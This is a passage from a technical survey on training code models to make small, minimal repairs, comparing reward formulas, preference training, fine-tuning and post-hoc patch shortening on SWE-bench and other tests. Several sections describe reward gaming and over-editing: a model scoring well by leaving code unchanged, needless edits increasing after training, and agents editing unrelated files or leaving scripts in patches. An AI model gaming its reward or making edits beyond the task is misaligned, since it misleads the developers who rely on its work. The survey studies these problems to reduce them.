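| None | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Exact-match reward | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The average exact-match reward was still about zero at the end of training, because the model hardly ever reproduced a developer's patch exactly. It can't have learned much from that reward except to avoid the −1 for a wrong format, yet the share of issues it resolved rose from 5.4% to 29.0%. Most of the improvement under the similarity reward probably also came from learning the format, with partial credit for resemblance adding about six percentage points.

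The complete system resolved 41.0% of the issues, the best published result for a model under 100 billion parameters in February 2025. It wrote 500 patches per issue. With 20 patches per issue, it resolved 33.6%. Although training did not use tests, the system relied on them to choose among the patches, and the model had written some of those tests itself.

That score is now mainly of historical interest, since Zhan and colleagues' much smaller 27-billion-parameter model resolved 67.9% even before training.

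### GAPO compares the edited code

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *GAPO*, used a similar reward for the small edits that programmers make while typing. They collected 51,844 tasks from developers at the Chinese company Tencent, mostly in Go, Python and Java. The model sees the code, the developer's recent edits and a marked region around the cursor, and writes a replacement for that region. If $\hat{e}$ is the model's replacement and $e^*$ the developer's, the reward is

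$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{1}[\hat{e} = e^*] + 1 - \frac{\text{ed}(\hat{e}, e^*)}{\max(|\hat{e}|, |e^*|)}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\hat{e} = e^*]$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and ed is the edit distance. An exact match earns 1 and everything else less than 0.5.

This formula compares finished code, whereas SWE-RL compares patches. Most of the finished code is code that nobody changed, so a model can score well by copying it. Suppose the marked region is the whole body of `count_passes`, with distances in tokens:

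| Model's output | Distance from the developer's version | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Changes `>` to `>=` | 0 | 1.00 |
| Changes `>` to `<` | 1/18 | 0.47 |
| Returns the code unchanged | 1/18 | 0.47 |
| Writes `if not s < cutoff:` | 2/19 | 0.45 |
| Rewrites the body | 13/18 | 0.14 |

Unchanged code earns nearly half the reward, slightly more than a correct fix worded differently from the developer's. The formula strongly discourages rewriting, but it also encourages a model to leave the code unchanged when it is unlikely to match the developer's change exactly.

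Comparing only the changed lines would reduce this problem. In *CoT-Edit*, Chen, Yang and Lin (2026) used a "fine-grained diff-based reward" to train a model that can reason before it edits. They report 60.2% edit accuracy on an industrial dataset and favorable results in tests with real users, but accuracy doesn't measure the size of the incorrect edits.

### When one attempt distorts the average

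A single unusual attempt can shift the group average that GRPO uses for comparison. Suppose seven attempts come close to the developer's edit, with rewards of 0.47, 0.46, 0.46, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 and 0.40, and the eighth is a rewrite that gets 0.03. The average is 0.39. GRPO then reinforces all seven, even the weakest, because the rewrite pulled the average below their rewards.

GAPO replaces the average with a value *Q* from the range where the rewards are densest. It sorts the rewards, finds the narrowest interval that holds half of them, and takes the median of that half. In the example, the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.47 and *Q* is 0.46. The advantage becomes

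$$A_i = \frac{r_i - Q}{S}, \qquad S^2 = \frac{(r_1 - Q)^2 + \dots + (r_G - Q)^2}{G - 1}$$

where *G* is the number of attempts and *S* measures how widely their rewards spread around *Q*.

| Reward | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with GAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | +0.58 | +0.06 |
| 0.46 (twice) | +0.51 | 0 |
| 0.40 | +0.07 | −0.36 |
| 0.03 | −2.61 | −2.60 |

Training discourages the rewrite just as strongly as before, but the other attempts no longer get credit merely for being better than it. If the unusual attempt is instead an exact match with a reward of 1, *Q* is still 0.46, so that attempt keeps its large advantage and the closest of the other attempts are no longer discouraged.

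The researchers measured how often rewards were skewed with an untrained 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. On 15.5% of the tasks, a few low rewards skewed the distribution, and on 14.4% a few high ones did. (The paper's text puts the total at 19.9%, but the two figures add up to 29.9%.) The researchers attribute the skew to noise, such as complicated context and developers' changing intentions. The reward formula must also contribute, because it can't produce a value between 0.5 and 1. One exact match among seven near misses therefore always gives a lopsided group, and that exact match is valuable information.

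### How much GAPO helped

GAPO raised the share of exact matches above GRPO's for all nine models the researchers trained, by 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points. The largest gain was for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, from 40.05% to 44.40%. Adding GAPO to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips tasks on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, raised the share by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

The gains are consistent, but the explanation for them is less convincing. When the researchers used *Q* in the numerator but kept the ordinary standard deviation in the denominator, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.23%, about the same as with GRPO. So the gain depended on the new denominator, which only rescales all the advantages in a group by the same factor. In the example above, the new denominator is 12% larger than the ordinary sample standard deviation. A change that small seems unlikely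 to add four points to the score. The scores are averages of three runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

Exact matches provide a little evidence about edit size, because an edit identical to the developer's is also the same size. After training with GAPO, 44.40% of the 7-billion-parameter model's edits matched exactly, so at least that share were no larger than the developer's. The other edits could have been any size.

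### Edits that nobody wanted

A reward for resemblance can also make a model edit more often. In *NES*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained models at the Chinese company Ant Group to suggest a programmer's next edit. They used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with DAPO. An exact match earned a reward of 1, an edit with a similarity *s* above 0.5 earned 0.5*s*, and anything else earned −1. Their tests included cases where the model should leave the code unchanged.

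| Model | Exact matches, before and after reinforcement learning | Correctly left unchanged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 25.0% → 28.3% | 91.0% → 84.3% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 26.7% → 28.8% | 89.2% → 81.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6% → 27.7% | 88.5% → 86.3% |

This is the closest any of these papers comes to measuring over-editing. Needless edits became more common with every model, which the researchers accepted because they considered it more important to suggest the edits programmers need.

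The formula and the mix of examples may explain the change. A small needless edit and a wrongly omitted small edit both earn a little under 0.5, so a model that can't tell whether an edit is needed does best by making whichever choice is more likely to match the developer exactly. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers settled on a mix in which 20% of the examples needed no edit. If the reinforcement learning data had the same mix, and the model matched 28% of the needed edits exactly, always editing would match the developer 22% of the time, while never editing would match 20% of the time. A larger share of unchanged examples would make never editing the better choice. Raising that share to 60% in supervised fine-tuning increased accuracy on unchanged code from 91.4% to 96.5%, but reduced exact matches from 20.9% to 17.3%.

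Microsoft chose a stricter rule for its inline suggestions, described in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. Any edit gets 0 if the reference answer is to make none. If the reference contains an edit, a language model grades the suggestion, using the reference as an example of a good answer, and the suggestion must score at least 0.8 to earn the reward. Fixed rules also limit the length of the patch and reject an edit if the code compiled before it but not after. Correct edits that differ from the reference can still earn the reward, but it now depends on another model's judgement instead of a simple comparison, and compiling is a much weaker check than passing tests.

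### Would resemblance make edits smaller?

The case for these rewards is mostly practical. Projects with a history of changes are far more common than projects whose tests run reliably. Comparing texts also takes almost no compute and gives a useful signal even when every attempt fails its tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports that rewards without test execution made training more stable. Similarity rewards worked best on easier problems, while checking the code without running it was more reliable on harder ones. The study used diffusion models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token, and it covered new code rather than edits.

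A developer's patch also shows how much change one person thought the task needed, which no test can show. But the patch isn't always a minimal fix. If half of it is unrelated cleanup, a model that makes only the fix scores 0.67 under SWE-RL's reward, so training would push the model to imitate the cleanup too.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that comparing text may keep the model from exploring other correct solutions. This should be less of a problem when the task leaves the model little choice. *SWE-Edit* (2026), which also uses a reward for matching a reference, trains an 8-billion-parameter model to carry out edits planned by another model. A language model wrote the training instructions after seeing the developer's change, so they can specify that change more closely than a bug report would.

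The reward is expected to favour small edits, but it can favour a larger one when the model is unsure where the bug is. Suppose the model suspects two lines equally and would need a patch of the same length for either. If it edits only one, it has a 50% chance of scoring 1. If it edits both, its patch contains the developer's and is twice as long, so it is certain to score 0.67. Editing both has the higher expected score unless a patch to the wrong line would score more than a third through accidental overlap. For a model that often can't locate the bug, this reward could encourage some over-editing while still discouraging full rewrites.

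The effect would be fairly easy to measure on bugs that have both tests and a developer's patch. Researchers could train one copy of a model with rewards for passing the tests and another with rewards for resembling the patch, then compare the sizes of the repairs that pass the tests.

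## AdaPatcher and PAFT: fine-tuning without reinforcement learning

The rewards described so far score repairs that the model writes during training. Researchers can also build a preference for small repairs into the training examples or into the loss, the number that fine-tuning minimizes. AdaPatcher is a repair system that trains on pairs of repairs, one of which keeps more of the original code than the other. PAFT is a fine-tuning method whose loss gives extra weight to copying code that should stay the same.

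### Finding the bug first

AdaPatcher, from *Less is More* by Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), uses two models to repair a program. (This Dai is not the one who studied reasoning length.) The first model, the bug locator, reads the problem description, the faulty program, a failed test and a trace of the program running on that test. The trace is written into the code as comments that list the variables that change after each line. For `count_passes` with scores 40, 50 and 60 and a cutoff of 50, it would show `total` rising only once, at 60. The locator then writes out the program with a minus sign before each line it predicts needs changing. The second model reads this marked program and writes the repaired one.

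Both models started as CodeLlama 7B, an open model from Meta. Each of the 50,023 training examples pairs a person's failed answer to a programming problem with a similar answer that passed, which the same person submitted later.

The locator sometimes marks the wrong lines, and a repair model trained only on correct marks might change those lines anyway. For part of the data, the researchers therefore trained the repair model on both the correct marks and the locator's marks, with the same repaired program as the target.

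### The code consistency rate

Dai and colleagues measure how much of the original code a repair keeps. If the faulty program has *k* lines, and the repair removes or changes *a* of them and adds or changes *b* lines, the code consistency rate is

$$\frac{k-a}{k-a+b}$$

This is the share of lines in the repaired program that come from the faulty one. (The paper defines *k* as the length of the repaired program, but the formula only works with the length of the faulty one.) For `count_passes`, *k* is 6:

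| Repair | *a* | *b* | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes `>` to `>=` | 1 | 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Also changes `scores` to `list(scores)` in the loop | 2 | 2 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Rewrites the body | 5 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Changes `>` to `>=` and adds 60 lines | 1 | 61 | 5/66 = 0.08 |

The rate drops sharply when a repair adds code, but it is a poor measure of how much code is lost. The rewrite discards the whole body and still scores 0.50 because it is short. A repair that only deletes lines scores 1, however many it deletes. Unchanged code would also score 1, so the researchers set its score to 0.

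### One preference pair

After supervised fine-tuning, the repair model generated its own candidates for the preference pairs. *Refine After Generation*, which reuses the data, reports 1,227 pairs of correct solutions whose consistency rates differ by at least 0.1, but Dai and colleagues describe the rejected solution as incorrect. If they are right, the pairs train the model for correctness as well as edit size.

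The first two repairs in the table would make a valid pair, since both pass and their rates differ by 0.17. The preferred one changes only the operator. The rejected one also makes a needless copy of the list:

```python
    for s in list(scores):
```

DPO can widen the gap between the two repairs' probabilities while making both less likely, as long as the rejected repair's probability falls further. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, and *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) both describe this kind of failure for answers that are nearly alike, as two repairs of the same program usually are. In this pair, every line after the loop header is identical, so making those lines less likely in the rejected repair can easily make them less likely in the preferred one too.

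AdaPatcher therefore uses DPO-Positive (DPOP), which adds a penalty if the preferred repair becomes less likely than it was before training. Let $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ be the changes in the natural logarithm of the probability of the preferred and the rejected repair. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-) - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta^+)\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid, β is 0.1 and λ is 5. Without the λ term, this is the ordinary DPO loss. With invented numbers for two possible results of training:

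| Result | $\Delta^+$ | $\Delta^-$ | DPO loss | DPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both repairs become less likely | −2 | −7 | 0.47 | 9.50 |
| The preferred repair becomes more likely | +1 | −4 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The gap widens by 5 in both rows, so DPO treats the results as equally good. But in the first row, the model has become about seven times less likely to write the one-token repair, which DPOP penalizes heavily.

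### How much the preference pairs helped

Dai and colleagues tested the system on 1,668 Python programs. Accuracy is the share of programs that pass all their tests after repair. All results are percentages.

| Repair model | Marks from the trained locator | Accuracy | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, untrained | no | 10.67 | 54.96 |
| CodeLlama, ordinary fine-tuning | no | 28.12 | 51.16 |
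| CodeLlama, AdaPatcher | yes | 31.95 | 57.18 |
| GPT-4o | no | 62.77 | 27.40 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 67.57 | 48.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 53.59 | 34.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 53.24 | 61.23 |

AdaPatcher repaired about four percentage points more of the programs than ordinary fine-tuning and kept six points more of the code. Little of this improvement came from the preference pairs. Without them, accuracy was 32.07% and consistency was 56.78%, so adding the pairs raised consistency by 0.4 points but led to two fewer correct repairs. The pairs helped more on programs over 20 lines long, raising consistency from 44.43% to 46.32%.

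Marking the faulty lines raised consistency much more. GPT-4o and Claude had no preference training, yet their scores rose by 21 and 27 points when the prompt included the marks. The marks probably work partly as an instruction to leave the other lines alone.

Dai and colleagues gave a commercial model no credit when it ignored the task and simply wrote a correct program. GPT-4o's accuracy of 62.77% may therefore understate how often its code passed.

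### PAFT: more weight on copied tokens

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives a token copied from the faulty program the same weight as a token that fixes it. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the copied tokens twice the weight.

To find them, PAFT aligns the faulty program with the fixed one, using the same kind of matching that SWE-RL uses to compare patches, but on tokens instead of characters. Every token of the fixed program inside a shared passage gets a weight $w_t$ of 2, and every other token gets 1. The loss is the weighted average

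$$\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad \ell_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after all the tokens before it.

The corrected `count_passes` has 26 Python tokens, of which 25 match the faulty version. With equal weights, the new `>=` carries 1/26 of the total weight, or 3.8%. With PAFT's weights, it carries 1/51, or 2.0%. This roughly halves the weight of the only token that fixes the bug, but it shifts weight to the 25 tokens that should stay the same, where a repair has far more chances to go wrong. If a model copies each of these tokens with a probability of 99%, it copies all 25 correctly 78% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 98% of the time.

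PAFT changes ordinary fine-tuning in two other ways. It includes the prompt in the loss, so the model also learns to predict the faulty program, and it orders each pass through the data from the smallest fixes to the largest. Training used only 1,535 pairs of faulty and fixed programs and a single consumer graphics card.

### Results on Java bugs

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models and tested them on Defects4J and on HumanEval-Java, a set of short buggy functions. Each cell lists results for the model before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after PAFT, in that order.

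| Model and test | pass@1 (%) | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Defects4J | 9.7 / 10.2 / 13.0 | 191 / 102 / 69 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Defects4J | 7.9 / 6.8 / 10.1 | 138 / 110 / 79 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Defects4J | 5.8 / 6.1 / 10.1 | 143 / 94 / 81 |
| Qwen3-8B, HumanEval-Java | 44.8 / 51.3 / 57.3 | 258 / 76 / 69 |
| OpenCoder-8B, HumanEval-Java | 30.9 / 33.0 / 50.4 | 233 / 100 / 74 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, HumanEval-Java | 11.0 / 19.1 / 21.7 | 285 / 113 / 103 |

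PAFT produced passing repairs more often and made smaller edits than ordinary fine-tuning in all six cases. But ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction in edit size on HumanEval-Java, so training on real fixes makes edits much smaller even without special weights. The edit sizes cover only passing repairs, and the three versions of a model don't solve the same bugs, so their edit sizes come from different sets of bugs.

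To see which change mattered, the researchers added them one at a time to DeepSeek-Coder and tested it on Defects4J:

| Training | pass@1 (%) | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.1 | 93.5 |
| Adding the loss on the prompt | 7.4 | 105.0 |
| Adding the order from small to large fixes | 8.3 | 111.2 |
| Adding double weight on copied tokens (full PAFT) | 10.1 | 80.7 |
| Quadruple weight instead of double | 8.2 | 106.9 |
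| Double weight, but no loss on the prompt | 9.8 | 112.2 |

The first two changes helped the model pass more tests but made its edits larger. Doubling the weight on copied tokens reversed that growth, which supports the idea behind the method. Quadrupling the weight should encourage even more copying, yet the edits were almost as large as with equal weights. Yang and colleagues suggest that too much weight on copying weakens what the model learns about the fix itself. That could explain the lower pass rate, but it doesn't obviously explain the larger edits. With so few passing repairs to average, some of the differences may be due to chance.

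On the same model and test, AdaPatcher passed 5.9% of the time and changed 112 characters on average, though it kept slightly more lines than PAFT (79.3% compared with 76.3%). Asking the untrained model for a minimal change raised its pass rate to 8.3% but didn't shrink its edits.

Yang and colleagues also asked three annotators to choose the more reasonable of two passing patches for each of 50 bugs. When the measures of edit size disagreed, character edit distance predicted the annotators' choices well, while counting changed lines or tokens did little better than guessing.

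### NextCoder: learning to edit without forgetting

Supervised fine-tuning on minimal fixes lowered the LiveCodeBench score of Zhu and colleagues' model by 14.9 points. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (Aggarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with models trained on many kinds of edit, from bug fixes to speed and security improvements. The training data consisted of about 127,000 examples written by language models and about as many real changes from GitHub.

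Their solution, SeleKT, limits how many of the model's weights end up different from the original:

1. Train all the weights for one pass through the data.
2. Subtract the original value of each weight from its new value.
3. Keep the largest 5% of these changes in each layer, and reset every other weight to its original value.
4. Repeat for the next pass.

If a weight moves from 0.40 to 0.43, it keeps the new value only if a change of 0.03 is among the largest 5%. Otherwise it returns to 0.40, but it can move again in the next pass, so the selection can change as training continues. LoRA, by contrast, fixes in advance which numbers training may adjust.

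The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The SeleKT version is called NextCoder. The first three columns are tests of editing, and the last two are tests of writing new code. All figures are percentages.

| Training | HumanEvalFix | CanItEdit | Aider | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 48.1 | 59.4 | 85.4 | 72.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.1 | 36.7 | 48.9 | 79.3 | 67.2 |
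| LoRA | 70.7 | 44.3 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 70.9 |
| SeleKT | 81.1 | 50.5 | 65.7 | 84.8 | 72.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse even at editing, which it was meant to improve. SeleKT improved editing and lost less than a point on each test of writing new code. Keeping 20% of the weight changes instead of 5% lowered the Aider score to 53.4%, so the strict limit seems to matter.

These tests measure whether edits are correct, and SeleKT does nothing to make them small. But it could be combined with training data that encourages small edits, such as the minimal fixes of Zhu and colleagues. This would show whether supervised fine-tuning has to damage a model's other abilities. SeleKT might also help models fix unfamiliar kinds of bugs, if they struggle with these because too many weights adapt to a narrow set of examples.

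### The limits of fixed examples

AdaPatcher, PAFT and NextCoder all train models on examples that the researchers collected before the training step. None of them scores new repairs that the model writes during that step.

During training, PAFT's model therefore always predicts the next token after a correct beginning. If it starts a repair of `count_passes` by renaming `total` to `count`, no training example shows it how to continue. Each program also has only one accepted fix, so a correct alternative such as `if not s < cutoff:` counts as a mistake.

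DPOP does use the model's own repairs, but the pairs are created before training, as they are with DPO. If the model stops writing `list(scores)` and starts adding a check for empty lists, the pairs may contain nothing to discourage the new check. This may partly explain why, in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, DPOP repaired fewer programs with unfamiliar bugs than reinforcement learning did and made slightly larger edits.

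Training on fixed examples takes fewer resources. PAFT needs only pairs of faulty and corrected code, with no tests during training, and AdaPatcher needs tests only to prepare its data. But both methods were designed for small models and single files or functions. *Refine After Generation* reports that when methods like AdaPatcher shrink patches to whole projects, they also resolve fewer issues.

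## RECAP: shortening patches after they are written

Teams that use a commercial model usually can't retrain it to make smaller edits. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues leave the repair model unchanged and pass its finished patch to a second model, RECAP, which writes a shorter version. They apply this to whole projects, whereas PRepair and AdaPatcher were designed for single functions or files. They also surveyed the size of existing systems' patches.

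### Patch sizes on SWE-bench Verified

The survey covers 28 systems that were on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified in November 2025. Each system combines a language model with a framework, the program through which the model searches and edits a project. For each issue a system resolved, the researchers divided the total number of lines its patch inserts and deletes by the total for the developer's patch. They then averaged these ratios for each system and subtracted 100%.

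The median system's successful patches changed 121.78% more lines than the developers' patches. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did, by 18% to 15,143%. The median system also edited 13% more files, and its patches added 44% more branching to the code.

The paper says that patches from all 28 systems exceed the developers' patches on all of these measures, but its table shows this only for changed lines. Patches from Agentless, for example, touched slightly fewer files and added less branching than the developers' patches.

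### Test files left in the patch

Four systems changed, on average, more than ten times as many lines as the developers did. Agents often write a test or a script to reproduce the bug, and these systems usually left such files in the patch.

One extra file can greatly distort the average. If a developer fixes `count_passes` by replacing one line, the patch has one deletion and one insertion, totaling 2. An agent that makes the same fix but leaves a 30-line script behind has a total of 32, or +1,500%. Even if the agent's patches for nine other issues match the developers', its average over all ten is +150%.

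Luo and colleagues checked by hand how many resolved issues had such extra files:

| Framework and model | Issues resolved | With test or reproduction files | Changed lines, compared with developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zai, GLM-4.6 | 341 | 320 (94%) | +15,143% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 168 | 136 (81%) | +1,009% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 333 | 43 (13%) | +691% |
| Refact, Claude Sonnet 4 | 372 | 200 (54%) | +654% |
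| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 359 | 6 (2%) | +127% |
| Lingxi, Claude Sonnet 4 | 373 | 0 | +82% |
| AutoCodeRover, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 231 | 0 | +21% |
| Agentless, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 254 | 0 | +18% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the agents. SWE-bench stores the developer's tests separately from the fix, so new tests count towards the size of an agent's patch but not the developer's. Some of the agents' tests might be welcome, since many projects expect a new test with each fix.

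Extra files don't explain all of the added size. In 13 of the 28 systems, fewer than 2% of the resolved issues had extra files, yet the median across those systems is still +82%. A typical successful patch is therefore probably closer to twice the size of the developer's patch than the extreme averages suggest.

### What goes with larger patches

The researchers also grouped the systems by how they work:

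| Group of systems | Changed lines, compared with developers |
|---|---|
| Revise a patch over several rounds | +406% |
| Don't revise | +96% |
| The 12 that resolve the most issues | +223% |
| The 12 that resolve the fewest | +118% |
| Explicitly ask for a minimal patch | +209% |
| Hint at it | +50% |
| Don't mention size | +191% |

(The averages for the most and least successful systems match the individual results only if the four extreme systems are excluded, which leaves 24.)

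The link between revision and larger patches fits Chai and colleagues' experiments, in which repeated attempts rarely made repairs more precise. But the survey shows only associations, as the researchers acknowledge, and most are weak. The effect size for revising is 0.21, so about 60% of the time, ignoring ties, a random patch from a system that revises is larger than one from a system that doesn't. A few huge patches probably account for much of the fourfold gap between the averages.

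Patch size may depend more on the framework than on how many issues a system resolves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote patches close to the developers' size in Agentless and AutoCodeRover, but its patches in SWE-agent were 11 times the developers' size, and it resolved fewer issues there. Within SWE-agent, systems that resolved more issues didn't consistently write larger patches. GPT-4o resolved 116 issues with patches that averaged 466% larger than the developers', while Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 312 with patches that averaged 276% larger.

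The paper concludes that asking for minimal patches barely affects their size. The survey can't establish this, since a team may have added the request because its system wrote large patches. A fair test compares the same system with and without the request. Zhu and colleagues did this for single functions, and the request led to smaller edits in all 50 settings.

### Four openly trained agents

Most systems in the survey use commercial models, whose training is largely secret. Several use models whose training is public, which makes it possible to compare their patches with what the training rewarded. Four of these are DeepSWE, Skywork-SWE, SWE-agent-LM and EntroPO.

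Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning, on 4,500 tasks from real projects. The tests-only reward was 1 if the patch passed a selection of tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

The other three learned from stronger models. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-SWE*, fine-tuned a model on 8,209 runs in which commercial models passed all the tests. *SWE-smith* (2025) introduced SWE-agent-LM, which was fine-tuned on rejection-sampled runs by models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, first fine-tuned their agent, EntroPO, on successful runs by GLM-4.5. They then trained it to prefer runs that pass the tests over runs that fail, with an extra term that keeps its solutions varied.

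| Agent | Training signal | Issues resolved | Changed lines, compared with developers | With test or reproduction files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Tests-only reward | 294 | +70% | 57 (19%) |
| Skywork-SWE | Imitation of passing runs | 235 | +227% | 42 (18%) |
| SWE-agent-LM | Imitation of a stronger model's runs | 201 | +4,462% | 201 (100%) |
| EntroPO | Imitation, then preference for passing runs | 302 | +4,503% | 239 (79%) |

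DeepSWE was trained with a tests-only reward, but its patches are the smallest of the four and well below the survey's overall median. This is evidence against the idea that tests-only rewards always lead to unusually large patches. It doesn't show that the reward had no effect, because nobody measured the patches of Qwen3-32B before training.

DeepSWE's training also had a safeguard against stray edits. Together AI explains that an agent may solve an issue in its first ten steps and then edit random files. Rewarding such a run would reinforce the random edits too. The developers therefore excluded every run that hit a limit on length, steps or time, so only patches the agent deliberately submitted could earn the reward.

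The comparison between DeepSWE and EntroPO is the most informative because both used the same framework, were trained on tasks from the same collection, and used tests to judge which runs were good. Their patch sizes still differ enormously, so judging runs by tests can't fully explain patch size.

EntroPO may have picked up the habit of leaving test files from its teacher, GLM-4.5. The most extreme system in the survey uses GLM-4.6, a later model in the same family. This explanation fits SWE-agent-LM less well. Its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, left such files in only 10 of its 312 successful patches when run in SWE-agent, although SWE-smith used different settings for the teacher and the student.

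Skywork-SWE's training tasks may have encouraged larger patches. Zeng and colleagues report that the developers' patches for those tasks averaged 74.2 edited lines, compared with 14.3 in SWE-bench Verified.

These patch sizes don't always describe an agent's ordinary output, either. The numbers of resolved issues match leaderboard entries in which DeepSWE and EntroPO wrote 16 patches per issue and Skywork-SWE wrote eight. A selection step then chose one patch for each issue. With a single attempt, DeepSWE resolves 42.2% of the issues instead of about 59%. If the selection step favours smaller or larger patches, it also affects the size comparison.

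### How RECAP works

RECAP receives the issue description, the relevant code and a finished patch. Its main part, the refiner, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B that Luo and colleagues trained to return a shorter patch with the same effect. In one of their examples, a patch handled four connection settings in four nearly identical `if` blocks, and the refiner replaced them with one loop.

The training data consists of 5,540 examples, nearly all of which pair a long patch with a shorter one:

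| Source | Examples | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaPatcher's data | 1,227 | Correct solution that rewrites more code | Correct solution that keeps more code |
| Mixed commits | 533 | Bug fix combined with unrelated changes | The bug fix alone |
| Issues from SWE-bench's training set | 3,780 | Long patch written by GPT-5.2 | Developer's patch |

For the third source, the researchers first had GPT-5.2 discard developer patches that weren't minimal. It kept 4,109 of 11,821, about a third. If its judgement is roughly right and SWE-bench Verified is similar, many of the developer patches in the survey also contain unnecessary changes. Comparing agents with those patches would then understate how much the agents over-edit.

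GPT-5.2 then created the long versions in two ways. It either padded the developer's patch with things like needless helper functions, extra checks and renamed variables, or wrote ten long patches from scratch, and the researchers kept the largest. In 328 examples, the input was already concise and the target was identical to it, which teaches the refiner to leave a good patch alone.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 4,718 examples. The targets included reasoning generated by Gemini 3 Flash that explains how to turn the long patch into the short one. The refiner started with single functions and moved on to mixed commits and whole projects.

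The remaining 822 examples were used for DPO. The preferred answer was the developer's patch, and the rejected answer was a patch from the fine-tuned refiner that was still larger than the developer's.

RECAP has three modes. In the default mode, it replaces every patch with its shorter version. In the second, a language model first judges whether shortening is worthwhile and safe. In the third, RECAP runs the tests and keeps the original if the shorter version fails.

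### Shorter patches without fewer resolved issues

The researchers tried RECAP on patches from four systems. Their baselines were Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt to shorten the patch, Atomizer (a method for separating unrelated changes in a commit), AdaPatcher and PRepair. Each cell gives the number of resolved issues out of 500, then the change in size compared with the developers' patches:

| Method | Agentless | Moatless | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
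|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patches | 254, +18% | 354, +133% | 333, +691% | 359, +127% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 215, +1% | 310, +22% | 303, +42% | 330, +8% |
| Atomizer | 94, +9% | 152, +123% | 116, +933% | 164, +109% |
| AdaPatcher | 204, +17% | 265, +85% | 271, +221% | 276, +100% |
| PRepair | 205, +19% | 252, +67% | 255, +462% | 264, +74% |
| RECAP, every patch | 258, −10% | 350, +5% | 357, +25% | 363, −3% |
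| RECAP, with a judge | 265, −8% | 348, +10% | 355, +32% | 365, +5% |
| RECAP, with tests | 280, −8% | 378, +14% | 375, +52% | 382, +15% |

In its default mode, RECAP reduced the average patch size from +242% to +4%, and three of the four systems resolved slightly more issues than before. Claude also shortened the patches considerably, but each system resolved 29 to 44 fewer issues.

The gains in the mode with tests are less impressive than they look because SWE-bench uses the same tests for its final score. RECAP therefore gets a second attempt at each issue and can discard that attempt if it would lower the score. A team would have its own tests, but usually none for a bug that hasn't been fixed yet.

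### Why the function-level methods lost issues

AdaPatcher and PRepair resolved between 49 and 102 fewer issues than the original systems. Luo and colleagues explain that both methods assume the fix lies within a small piece of code, which often isn't true in a large project. A fix may add an argument to a function in one file and require matching changes in every file that calls it.

The comparison also put these two methods at a disadvantage because they write repairs from scratch, without the original patch. They had to re-solve every issue that the first system had already solved, whereas RECAP started from a patch that often worked.

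The results for these two methods are also puzzling. PRepair's patches averaged +19% for Agentless and +462% for SWE-agent, even though PRepair didn't receive either system's patches as input. Both methods also resolved over 40% of the issues for every system, far more than one would expect from the 7-billion-parameter models they were built on. The researchers may have used a stronger model, or kept some of the original patches when a method produced nothing usable.

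Atomizer failed for a different reason. It tries to extract the bug fix from a patch, but nothing ensures that the extracted part works by itself. If it classifies a necessary helper function as unrelated, the fix breaks.

### Fixes that RECAP broke and repaired

In the default mode, RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had resolved their issue, about one in 14, and turned 121 failing patches into working ones. A team that applies RECAP without good tests would risk losing some working fixes, even if the total number of working patches goes up.

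Luo and colleagues take the repaired patches as a sign that unnecessary edits can cause failures. This is plausible for SWE-agent, which wrote very long patches and had the most repaired (43). But RECAP also repaired 31 patches from Agentless, whose successful patches were already close to the developers' size. A simpler explanation is that a capable second model reexamined the issue and found some of the mistakes.

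### What each stage of training adds

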